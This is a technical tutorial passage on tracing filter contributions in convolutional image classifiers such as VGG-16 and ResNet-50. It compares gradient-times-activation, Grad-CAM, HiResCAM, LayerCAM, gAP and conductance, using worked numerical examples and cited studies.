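# Tracing filter contributions across the layers of convolutional networks with gradient-based attribution

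## Filters, activations and gradients: what has to be traced

A convolutional neural network is a program, most often used to classify images, that passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of small pattern detectors, called filters. Training on labeled examples determines the numbers in each filter. Filters in the first layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color. Later filters respond to combinations of earlier ones, and some of those combinations correspond to recognizable things such as a wheel or a dog's head. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

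Tracing filter contributions means starting from the network's score for a particular image and finding which late filters raised or lowered it, then which earlier filters made those late ones respond, and so on back toward the pixels. Many tracing methods rely on gradients, which deep-learning software already computes to train the network. Gradients take little computation to obtain, but they are fairly easy to misread.

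### From pixels to a class score

VGG-16 is a convenient network to learn on because its layers form a single chain with no side branches, and much of the work on attribution uses it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built it at Oxford and described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It takes a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

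A filter in a convolutional layer is a small block of weights. In VGG-16 the block covers 3 × 3 positions and runs through every channel of the layer below (a channel is one filter's output over all positions; the three color planes play that role for the first layer). The network slides the block across its input one position at a time. At each stop it multiplies weights by inputs, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$:

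$$z^k_{ij} = b^k + \sum_m \sum_{u,v} w^{k}_{m,uv}\, A^m_{i+u,\,j+v}, \qquad A^k_{ij} = \max(0,\, z^k_{ij})$$

Here $m$ runs over the channels of the layer below and $(u,v)$ over the nine positions. The second step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. The resulting grid $A^k$ is the filter's feature map for this image, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron.

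Tracing is necessary because of the sum over $m$. A first-layer filter has 27 weights, which one can print as a small color image. A filter in the last convolutional layer has 4,608 weights, nine for each of the 512 channels below, and they can't be shown as an image in this way. They specify how to combine the feature maps of the layer below, each of which is itself a combination of earlier feature maps.

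Max-pooling between some of the layers keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of every feature map. VGG-16 pools five times. The convolutional layers between one pooling and the next all have the same resolution and form a stage.

| Stage | Convolutional layers | Filters per layer | Size of each feature map | Image patch that can affect one activation in the stage's last layer |
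|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 × 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 × 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 × 196 |

The network has 13 convolutional layers. Their usual names give the stage and then the layer within it, so conv5-3 is the third layer of the fifth stage. The patches in the last column grow because a 3 × 3 filter on top of another 3 × 3 filter covers 5 × 5 positions, and each pooling layer doubles the step between neighbouring positions. One activation in conv5-3 therefore depends on most of the image, although it is a single cell in a 14 × 14 grid.

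Three fully connected layers follow the fifth pooling layer, and each of their units takes input from every unit in the layer below. The first two have 4,096 units each and the third has 1,000, one per class. The third layer outputs the class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. Traces usually start from a class's score before softmax, because its probability can rise just because another class's score fell, and the trace would then partly explain the other class.

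*PCACE* (2021), a paper on ranking the units of convolutional networks, reports that picturing every channel in VGG-16 would take 4,224 images, one per filter.

### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a class score with respect to one activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation changed slightly while the rest of its layer stayed fixed. A gradient of 2 means raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. A negative gradient means raising the activation slightly would lower the score.

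Backpropagation computes these rates for every neuron in one backward sweep. It starts at the score $y$ and goes down a layer at a time, using the chain rule. If $a_m$ is a neuron in one layer and $a_k$ runs over the neurons in the layer above, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_m} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_m}$$

A neuron affects the score only through the neurons above it, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by how strongly the neuron affects that one. Across a convolution, this factor is the connecting weight. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max-pooling passes it only to the largest of the four values. In training, engineers use the same sweep to find how the network's error depends on its weights, and then adjust the weights. In attribution, the weights stay fixed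 and the sweep is used to find how the score depends on the activations for one image.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a filter's activation, not how large that activation is, so a filter can have a large gradient on an image where it did not fire at all. The simplest remedy is to multiply the gradient by the activation. An activation of 3 with a gradient of −0.5 gives −1.5, a first estimate of how much the neuron changed the score compared with an activation of zero. The estimate is exact if the network above the neuron stays linear as the activation drops to zero, but ReLUs and pooling often make it nonlinear.

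### Strong responses that count against the class

Identifying the important filters requires gradients as well as activations. A ReLU's output is never negative, so we cannot tell from a filter's activation whether the layers above add its response to the class score or subtract it.

Perera and Patel (2019), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, give an example from ResNet-50, a later network. Its last step averages each final feature map over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages for every class, so the sign of a filter's weight determines whether its activation raises or lowers the class score. For the class "sand snake", the filters with the largest positive weights respond to snake-like shapes. Those with the most negative weights respond to patterns unrelated to a sand snake's appearance, and they lower the snake score when they fire.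 A filter that is negative for one class is positive for some other class, so a filter can be called positive or negative only with respect to a particular class.

Filters that fail to activate can also affect the result. The same paper describes a VGG-16 trained on 128 kinds of object, including calculators but not playing cards. The network gave a picture of playing cards a high calculator score because the picture activated some of the filters that raise that score and, by chance, too few of those that lower it. A list of the most active filters would show only the first of these causes.

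Ablation tests what a filter did by replacing its output with a fixed value (zero, or its average over many images), running the network again and measuring what changes. The reverse test, preservation, keeps a chosen set of filters and removes the others. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used ablation to check several measures of importance on GoogLeNet, another image classifier, with 100 ImageNet images. They switched off one filter at a time by setting its bias to minus infinity, so that the ReLU returned zero everywhere, and recorded the drop in the top class's score before softmax. For the ten top-ranked filters on each image, the correlation with that drop was 0.07 for activation and 0.92 for gradient times activation.

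The second figure makes the gradient look better than it is, because the test resembles the measure. Removing a single filter is close to taking a gradient with a large step, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. This similarity does not affect the first figure, though a correlation over only the top ten filters tends to be lower than one over a whole layer. Even with a generous allowance for that, activation is a poor guide to which filters the score depended on.

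Neuroscience distinguishes a unit's receptive field, which is what drives it, from its projective field, which is what it drives. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) define a unit's contribution as the two combined, and point out that an activation reflects only the receptive field. They computed contributions in ResNet-50 for all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. At every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. They also found that one channel can help the class at some positions and hurt it at others. These two effects were correlated across channels in early layers, but less so in later ones. Saying that a filter supports the class therefore describes its contribution summed over positions, and in an early layer that sum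 may be a small difference between large positive and negative contributions.

A unit can also be highly active and make almost no net difference to a class score. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in a small digit classifier that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3, though it had large effects on the scores for 8 and 9.

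### CAM and Grad-CAM

The best-known way to join activations to their effect on a class is the heatmap. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end the way ResNet-50 does. Write the pooling as a plain sum over positions and leave out the bias. The score for class $c$ is then a weighted sum of pooled feature maps, and one can swap the order of the two sums:

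$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The values of the heatmap $M_c$ add up exactly to the class score. Each value is a sum over filters $k$, and each term $w^c_k A^k_{ij}$ in that sum is the contribution of one filter at one position. The filter contributions in the last layer of such a network therefore need no estimation.

CAM works only with certain architectures. It needs pooling where VGG-16 has fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers in their VGG network with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters followed by pooling, then trained the network further. Its error rate on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and strictly speaking, the heatmaps explain the altered network rather than the original.

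Grad-CAM does without the surgery. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the classifier's weight by the gradient of the score $y^c$, taken before softmax and averaged over the $Z$ positions of the feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a network built for CAM, a filter's gradient is the same at every position and equals $w^c_k$, or $w^c_k/Z$ if the pooling divides by $Z$. Averaging the gradient therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM produces the CAM weights up to a constant that rescaling the map for display removes. In an unmodified VGG-16, the gradient varies by position, and averaging discards that variation. A filter whose gradient is positive on the left of the image and equally negative on the right gets a weight of zero, however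 strongly it fired on either side.

Selvaraju and colleagues apply a final ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the class score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well and located the target less accurately. They then enlarge the map, a 14 × 14 grid for VGG-16, and lay it over the photograph.

Many later methods keep this form. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and wrote the common form as a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a function such as ReLU. Much of the difference between methods is in how they pick the weights. The researchers also caution that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which may differ from causal contribution.

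### What the single heatmap leaves out

In conv5-3, Grad-CAM sums 512 weighted feature maps into a heatmap of 196 values, which shows where the evidence lay but not which filters supplied or opposed it. For example, the heatmap shows 5 at a position where one filter adds 5 and the rest add nothing. It also shows 5 if, on another image, the same filter adds 9 and a second filter subtracts 4. When the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones, the ReLU sets the value to zero, so the position looks the same as one where no filter fired.

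That loss is easy to repair by keeping the separate terms $\alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}$ as well as their sum. It is harder to recover how filters in earlier layers contributed. Each filter's response in conv5-3 came from some mixture of the 512 channels in conv5-2, so there are 262,144 pairs of filters between these two layers alone, and the heatmap contains no information about any of them.

Applied to conv3-3, Grad-CAM gives each of the layer's 256 filters a weight for the class score, but that weight combines the effects of every route from the filter to the score. Someone studying one filter in conv5-3 therefore can't tell from the weight whether the conv3-3 filter acted through that filter or through others. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps were much less specific to the class in the shallower layers of a ResNet.

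Tracing through the layers therefore involves two questions: which earlier filters made a given filter respond, and whether that response mattered to the decision. The target, meaning the number being split into contributions, is the filter's own activation for the first question and the class score for the second. In a photograph of a dog behind a wire fence, a late filter for grid patterns may respond strongly, and a trace may correctly lead from it to earlier filters for crossing lines, even though the dog score barely depends on any of them. Ablation can check both answers if one measures the late filter's activation for the first and the dog score for the second. Gradient-based activation propagation (gAP), the method of *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (2022), starts with the first question and splits a single filter's response among the filters below it.

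## Splitting one filter's response among the filters below it

The gAP step divides the activation of one filter at one position among the filters of a lower layer. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, designed it to run on a trained network without retraining it or changing its architecture. If the two layers are adjacent, the step recovers the exact products that the network added up to get the response, and anyone can check the result by hand. If there are other layers in between, the formulas stay the same but predict the effect of removing a filter less reliably.

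### The calculation

The target is the activation $t = A^k_{xy}$ of filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the upper layer. Since a feature map holds many activations, Cheng and colleagues pick the one that contributed most to the target one level higher. A class score can also be the target. They treat the scores as one more layer, with one channel per class and one position per channel.

Backpropagation then starts from $t$ and runs down to the lower layer. It gives a gradient for every position $(i,j)$ of every lower filter $m$, and one multiplies that gradient by the activation at the same position:

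$$G^m_{ij} = \frac{\partial t}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad C^m_{ij} = G^m_{ij}\,A^m_{ij}$$

The grid $C^m$ is the contribution map of filter $m$. (The paper's own term is "activation map", which is easy to confuse with the feature map.) Averaging the grid over its $Z$ positions gives the filter's score, and the largest entry marks its peak position:

$$s_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} C^m_{ij}, \qquad (\hat\imath,\hat\jmath) = \arg\max_{(i,j)} C^m_{ij}$$

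The filters with the highest scores contributed most to the response. To trace further down, one repeats the process with a high-scoring filter's activation at its peak position as the new target.

All filters in a layer have the same $Z$, so dividing by it changes the size of their scores but not their ranking. In conv5-2, for example, $Z$ is 196, so one has to multiply the scores by 196 before comparing them with the response.

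The target activation must be above zero, because a ReLU that outputs zero also blocks the gradient, making every contribution zero. The step therefore cannot explain why a filter stayed inactive, and such inactivity was part of the reason a network mistook the playing cards for a calculator. To explain it, one can use the filter's value before the ReLU, $z^k_{xy}$, as the target. Its gradients with respect to the layer just below are the filter's weights, whether $z^k_{xy}$ is positive or negative, and the contributions show which filters lowered it.

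### An example with two filters

In a small example, an upper filter takes input from four positions in each of two lower filters. (A filter in conv5-3 takes input from nine positions in each of 512.) Lower filter 1 has activations (2, 0, 1, 3) at those positions, and the upper filter's weights for them are (1, −1, 0, 2). Lower filter 2 has activations (1, 4, 0, 2), with weights (−1, −0.5, 1, 0). The upper filter's bias is −1.

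Filter 1 contributes 2 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 8, and filter 2 contributes −1 − 2 + 0 + 0 = −3. Adding the bias of −1 gives 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. Because this sum is positive, the ReLU leaves both it and the gradient unchanged. The gradient at each position therefore equals the weight there, so we can compute these contributions by backpropagation without looking up the weights.

Filter 1's peak is the fourth position, which supplied 6 of its 8 units. The next target would be the filter's activation there, which is 3, and the 2 units from the first position would go untraced. The peak rule makes little sense for filter 2, because its largest contribution is 0. The smallest entry is more useful for finding where a filter opposed the response, and for filter 2 that is the −2 at the second position.

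The two contributions add up to 5, although the response is 4. The difference is the bias. Between neighbouring layers, for any response above zero,

$$\sum_m\sum_{i,j} C^m_{ij} = t - b^k$$

The corresponding equation in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* leaves out the bias, so as printed it holds only for a filter whose bias is zero. The omission does not affect the ranking of the lower filters, because the bias belongs to none of them. It does affect percentages. Filter 1 supplied 200% of the response but 160% of the sum of the contributions, so reported shares need to be labeled with the total used. It is better to list the bias separately than to spread it over the filters. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, so a map with $D$ entries cannot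 summarize it.

A filter's contribution predicts the effect of ablating it only if the ReLU's input doesn't fall below zero. Setting filter 2's activations to zero leaves 8 − 1 = 7, so the response rises by 3, as its contribution of −3 predicts. Setting filter 1's activations to zero leaves −3 − 1 = −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the response falls by 4 instead of 8. Of the 8 units that filter 1 contributed, 3 offset filter 2's contribution and 1 offset the bias, leaving a response of 4.

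Between neighbouring layers, the prediction can fail only in this way and is easy to correct. Zeroing a filter whose contributions add up to $c$ lowers a response $t$ by $c$ or by $t$, whichever is smaller. Ablating filters one at a time therefore cannot always confirm their ranking by contribution. If two filters contributed 8 and 5 to a response of 4, removing either would bring the response to zero, and only the value before the ReLU would show which had contributed more.

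### Averaging the gradient first

Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by activations, but it first averages each filter's gradient over the feature map. Suppose the four positions in the example are the whole map. Filter 1's average gradient is 0.5 and its activations sum to 6, so its total under Grad-CAM is 3 instead of 8. Filter 2's average gradient is −0.125 and its activations sum to 7, so its total is −0.875 instead of −3.

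| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1: activation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Filter 1: gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Filter 1: gradient × activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Filter 1: average gradient × activation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Filter 2: activation | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Filter 2: gradient | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Filter 2: gradient × activation | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
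| Filter 2: average gradient × activation | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

Averaging the gradient also credits positions that had no effect. Filter 1 fired at position 3, but the upper filter's weight there is zero. That activation did not affect the response, yet the averaged gradient still assigns it a contribution of 0.5.

A standard identity shows what goes missing. Write $g_p$ and $a_p$ for a filter's gradient and activation at position $p$, $n$ for the number of positions, and bars for averages:

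$$\sum_p g_p a_p = n\,\bar g\,\bar a + \sum_p (g_p - \bar g)(a_p - \bar a)$$

Grad-CAM's total is the first term, which is what the filter would have contributed if it had fired equally strongly everywhere. The second term depends on where the filter fired. For filter 1, the second term is 5, more than half of the contribution. This term is often the interesting one in a trace because convolutional filters detect arrangements. It can be nearly the whole contribution when the upper filter detects a boundary, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

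Full-sized feature maps make the problem worse. An activation in conv5-3 depends on only nine of the 196 positions in each conv5-2 feature map, and the gradient is zero at the other 187. After averaging, all 196 positions have the same small weight, so the contribution map shows a contribution wherever the lower filter was active, including at positions that do not affect the conv5-3 activation.

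The two calculations sometimes agree when the target is a class score, as it usually is in Grad-CAM. In a network built for CAM, which ends in global average pooling, a filter's gradient is the same at every position, so the second term vanishes. Cheng and colleagues use this to show that summing gAP's contribution maps in such a network gives the Grad-CAM map, apart from a constant factor and Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The agreement ends one layer further down, where the target is a filter's response at one position and the gradient varies across the map.

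In standard VGG-16, the two calculations differ even for the class score. The last pooling layer outputs a 7 × 7 grid for each of the 512 filters, and the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each of these 25,088 values. Adding up gAP's maps gives a different heatmap, HiResCAM.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM as a correction to Grad-CAM. For a class score $y$, it drops the averaging:

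$$H_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^m_{ij}}\,A^m_{ij}$$

Each term of the sum is a gAP contribution with the class score as the target. One criticism of Grad-CAM is that its single weight per filter can only rescale the whole feature map or flip its sign, so it cannot raise one position while lowering another, even when the gradients indicate that it should.

Draelos and Carin prove that the HiResCAM map of the last convolutional layer is exact for networks that end in one fully connected layer, with or without pooling. The score in these networks is a weighted sum of activations plus a bias, so the gradient for each activation is its weight. Each value in the map is therefore the sum of the score's terms at that position, and the values add up to the score minus the bias. The proof does not extend to VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Draelos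 and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that had such a guarantee for every architecture and layer and also produced consistently class-specific maps.

One experiment measured the effect of averaging on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. The mean distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true one ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, which follows from the theorem because the true map in these networks is the HiResCAM map. The experiment adds evidence that averaging visibly changes the map for ordinary photographs.

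Averaging the gradients may distort the list of top filters less than it distorts the map. In one photograph for which Draelos and Carin show the intermediate steps, 10 of the layer's 512 filters were among the 12 largest contributors to both the HiResCAM map and the Grad-CAM map. But this is a single image with a class score as the target, and averaging can introduce more error when tracing one filter's response to a filter below it.

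A heatmap that looks right is poor evidence of what the network used. Paid raters judged Grad-CAM's highlighted areas bigger than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 classes, and Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines on average. Draelos and Carin reply that a network may recognize a train by its tracks, in which case an accurate map should highlight the tracks. A map can also highlight areas the network does not use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and still found positive scores there. CAM variants still usually give each filter a single weight, according to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026).

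LayerCAM multiplies position by position for a more practical reason. Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer are too coarse for tasks that need an object's exact location, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted reliable ones from earlier layers, whose grids are finer. Common software versions of the method set negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \max\big(0,\,G^m_{ij}\big)\,A^m_{ij}\Big)$$

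In the worked example, this leaves filter 1 with a contribution of 8 and filter 2 with 0, because filter 2's only positive weight falls on a position where it did not fire. This may be a sensible choice for locating an object, but it is a bad one for tracing filters because it hides all negative contributions, and the contributions no longer add up to the response minus the bias.

Not every account of LayerCAM includes the clipping of negative gradients. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) gives the formula with the original gradients, which makes LayerCAM the same as HiResCAM followed by a ReLU. It is therefore worth checking how a LayerCAM program treats negative gradients before using it to compute filter contributions.

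Position-wise gradients can also make heatmaps less stable. When Zimmermann and Loho compared heatmap methods on VGG-16, LayerCAM, applied to a middle layer, scored highest on a test that alters the most highlighted pixels first. But its maps were also the least stable under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity of at least 2.66, compared with at most 1.15 for the other methods.

### Steps that cross several layers

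Cheng and colleagues mostly skip layers to keep the number of pictures manageable, going from the last layer of one stage to the last layer of the stage below. On a photograph of a person, for example, they traced filter 277 in conv5-3 to filters 131, 255 and 452 in conv4-3. A max-pooling layer and two convolutional layers lie between these filters. Away from the borders, one activation in conv5-3 depends on 17,408 neurons in those two convolutional layers, each with a bias and a ReLU.

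The gradient works despite this because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. On a given image, every ReLU is either on or off and every pooling block has one largest value. With these fixed, only multiplication and addition remain, so the target is a linear function of the lower layer's activations. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) writes this function with an indicator that sets the output of each inactive neuron to zero. The gradient of the target with respect to a lower activation is that activation's coefficient in the function. It equals the product of the weights along each chain of active neurons connecting the two, summed over all such chains.

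A small network shows what can happen. Let two lower filters have one activation each, $P = 2$ and $Q = 1$, and put two neurons between them and the target:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2P - Q + 2) = 5, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,-P + Q) = 0$$
$$t = \max(0,\,h_1 + 2h_2 - 1) = 4$$

The second neuron is off, so the local linear map is $t = 2P - Q + 2 - 1$. $P$ contributes 4, $Q$ contributes −1, and the two biases together contribute 1. Removing $Q$ raises the response from 4 to 5, as predicted. Removing $P$ lowers the response to 2 instead of the predicted 0, because the second neuron switches on without $P$ and adds 2 to the target. The gradient doesn't include that neuron's effect because the neuron was off on the original image.

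Attribution can also err in the opposite direction and give an indispensable lower filter a contribution of zero. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. Its value is 1 and its gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no contribution and the whole value is attributed to a bias. Yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the value to 0. In a convolutional network, this happens when a lower filter has silenced an intermediate neuron that would otherwise have suppressed the target. One response to this problem is integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual input.

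The bias remainder grows as well. For a step of any length, the full account of a positive response is

$$t = \sum_m\sum_{i,j} G^m_{ij}A^m_{ij} + \sum_n \frac{\partial t}{\partial z_n}\,b_n$$

where $n$ runs over all neurons above the lower layer, up to and including the target, and $z_n$ and $b_n$ are a neuron's value before its ReLU and its bias. Between neighbouring layers the second sum is just the target's own bias. Srinivas and Fleuret prove the formula for a network's output and its input image. Without biases, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and for such a function gradient times input gives back the output exactly. Treating each bias as an extra input then extends the result to networks that have them.

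Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, wrote out the corresponding sum for every layer. In one example, VGG-16 gave a photograph of a gazelle a score of 23.7 for the gazelle class. The contributions of layer 6 plus the bias terms of layers 7 to 16 added up to that score, as did the equivalent sum starting from any other layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the total is the score itself, not its change from a baseline. The bias part varies from image to image because a neuron's bias counts only when the neuron is active.

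How much the remainder matters depends on the network. When Grabska-Barwińska set all the biases in VGG-16 to zero, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point and the heatmaps from each layer hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95. But ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel with averages recorded during training and adds a learned shift. These operations act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. On the gazelle photograph, ResNet-50's class score was 18.3, but in many layers the contributions added up to a negative number. After Grabska-Barwińska retrained the network while gradually removing its biases, the contributions in every layer summed to the new score of 20.2.

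Grabska-Barwińska concluded that an exact sum does little to improve a heatmap, because the best maps from the original ResNet-50 were about as good as those from the version without biases. The remainder matters more in a table of filter contributions, because a filter's "share" of the response means little if the contributions add up to a value with the wrong sign. In a network with batch normalization, one should at least compare the sum with the target before reporting percentages.

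Max-pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so at least three quarters of a contribution map in conv4-3 is zero when the target lies in conv5-3. This can make the map misleading about positions. If the values in a block are 3.0, 2.9, 1 and 0, the 3.0 gets all the credit, although deleting it alone would lower the pooled value by only 0.1. Pooling by itself introduces no error into the total for a filter set to zero, because it treats each filter's map separately. In this example, deleting the whole filter lowers the pooled value by 3.0, which matches the contribution. Pooling does affect the choice of the next target, because the peak may be one of two nearly equal neighbours, and a slight change to the image could move it to the other.

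Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation covers adjacent layers. They defend the longer steps empirically, citing correlations of about 0.9 or higher between filter scores and ablation in VGG-16. Stepping through every convolutional layer instead gives the exact split, but it takes 12 steps to get from conv5-3 to conv1-1, while their method takes four to reach conv1-2.

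## Choosing a score and ranking the filters

A trace keeps only a few filters at each step, so the ranking method affects which filters it includes. gAP ranks them by gradient times activation. Several other proposed scores can rank different filters highest for the same image.

| Score | Value for a neuron with activation $y$ and target $F$ |
|---|---|
| Activation | $y$ |
| Gradient | $\partial F/\partial y$ |
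| Gradient × activation | $y\,\partial F/\partial y$ |
| Internal influence | The gradient, averaged over a chosen set of inputs |
| Conductance | The gradient times the change in $y$, added up on the way from a baseline image to the actual one |
| Shapley value | The effect of adding the neuron to a set of others, averaged over such sets |

The target can be a class score or one filter's response. A filter's score is usually the sum of its neurons' scores, but computing a Shapley value involves adding or removing the whole filter.

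*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced internal influence. For a single image, it is the gradient. Averaged over all images of a class, it identifies the neurons to which the class's output is generally sensitive. Like the plain gradient, it leaves out the activation.

Leino and colleagues also showed how much the choice of target matters. They ranked the filters in VGG-16's conv4-1 by their influence on the output for "sports car" minus the output for "convertible". In most of their images, the top filter responded to the region around the car's roof, where the two kinds of car differ. The same target works for the other gradient-based scores, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

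### Integrated gradients and conductance

Conductance grew out of integrated gradients, a method for finding the contributions of pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and turn it gradually into the actual image $x$. The points on the way are $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The contribution of pixel $i$ is its total change times its average gradient along the way:

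$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the target changes along the path at the rate $dF/d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The contributions add up to the target's change from its baseline value, a property called completeness. It holds for ReLU networks because their gradient exists almost everywhere.

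The same argument works for a hidden layer. As the image brightens, the activation $y_j$ of each neuron in the layer changes too. If every route from the pixels to the target passes through this layer, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

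The layer's conductances therefore also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Every convolutional layer in VGG-16 meets the condition, but a layer inside one of ResNet-50's blocks does not, because a shortcut connection carries part of the signal around it.

Dhamdhere and colleagues, who introduced conductance, wrote $dy_j/d\alpha$ out as a sum over pixels, $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$. Keeping the terms separate shows which pixels a neuron's conductance came from. It also makes the calculation slow, which is why they limited their ablation study to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that one can skip the pixels and record only how the activation changes over $n$ steps:

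$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{\alpha = k/n}\Big(y_j(k/n) - y_j((k-1)/n)\Big)$$

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. By completeness, the layer's conductances should add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$. If they don't, there were too few steps.

A simpler idea is to treat the hidden layer as the input and move its activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their final ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this can contradict the attribution to the pixels. Suppose the hidden neurons are $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, and the output is $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$, which equals $x_1x_2$. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input half of the output. Each neuron depends on only one input, so each should also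 get half, and conductance gives that answer. The straight line through the hidden layer gives $y_1$ one third and $y_2$ two thirds. (The paper gives 2/3 for $y_1$ because it drops a factor of one half, but the argument holds either way.)

A filter that is inactive on both the black image and the photograph can still have a nonzero conductance if it activates partway along the path between them and the gradient differs between the rise and fall of its activation. Conductance can also miss the contribution of dark objects. Integrated gradients gives black pixels no contribution when the baseline is black. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) illustrates this with a network that has to recognize a blackbird. By the same reasoning, a neuron whose patch of the image is entirely black never changes along the path, so its conductance is zero.

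The mathematical case for these methods is weaker than it first appeared. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrating gradients along some path is the only approach that satisfies completeness and three other requirements. They took the result from the economics of cost sharing, where higher demand never lowers the total cost. Neural networks don't behave this way, since a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and Lundstrom and colleagues proved that the claim is false for them without a further requirement. For hidden layers, Dhamdhere and colleagues proved a related theorem in a simplified, discrete setting, but they acknowledge that the theorem does not single out the path that conductance uses.

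### Saturation and overshoot

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two tiny networks to show how gradient times activation can fail. Both examples contain a misprint, so the versions here differ slightly from theirs.

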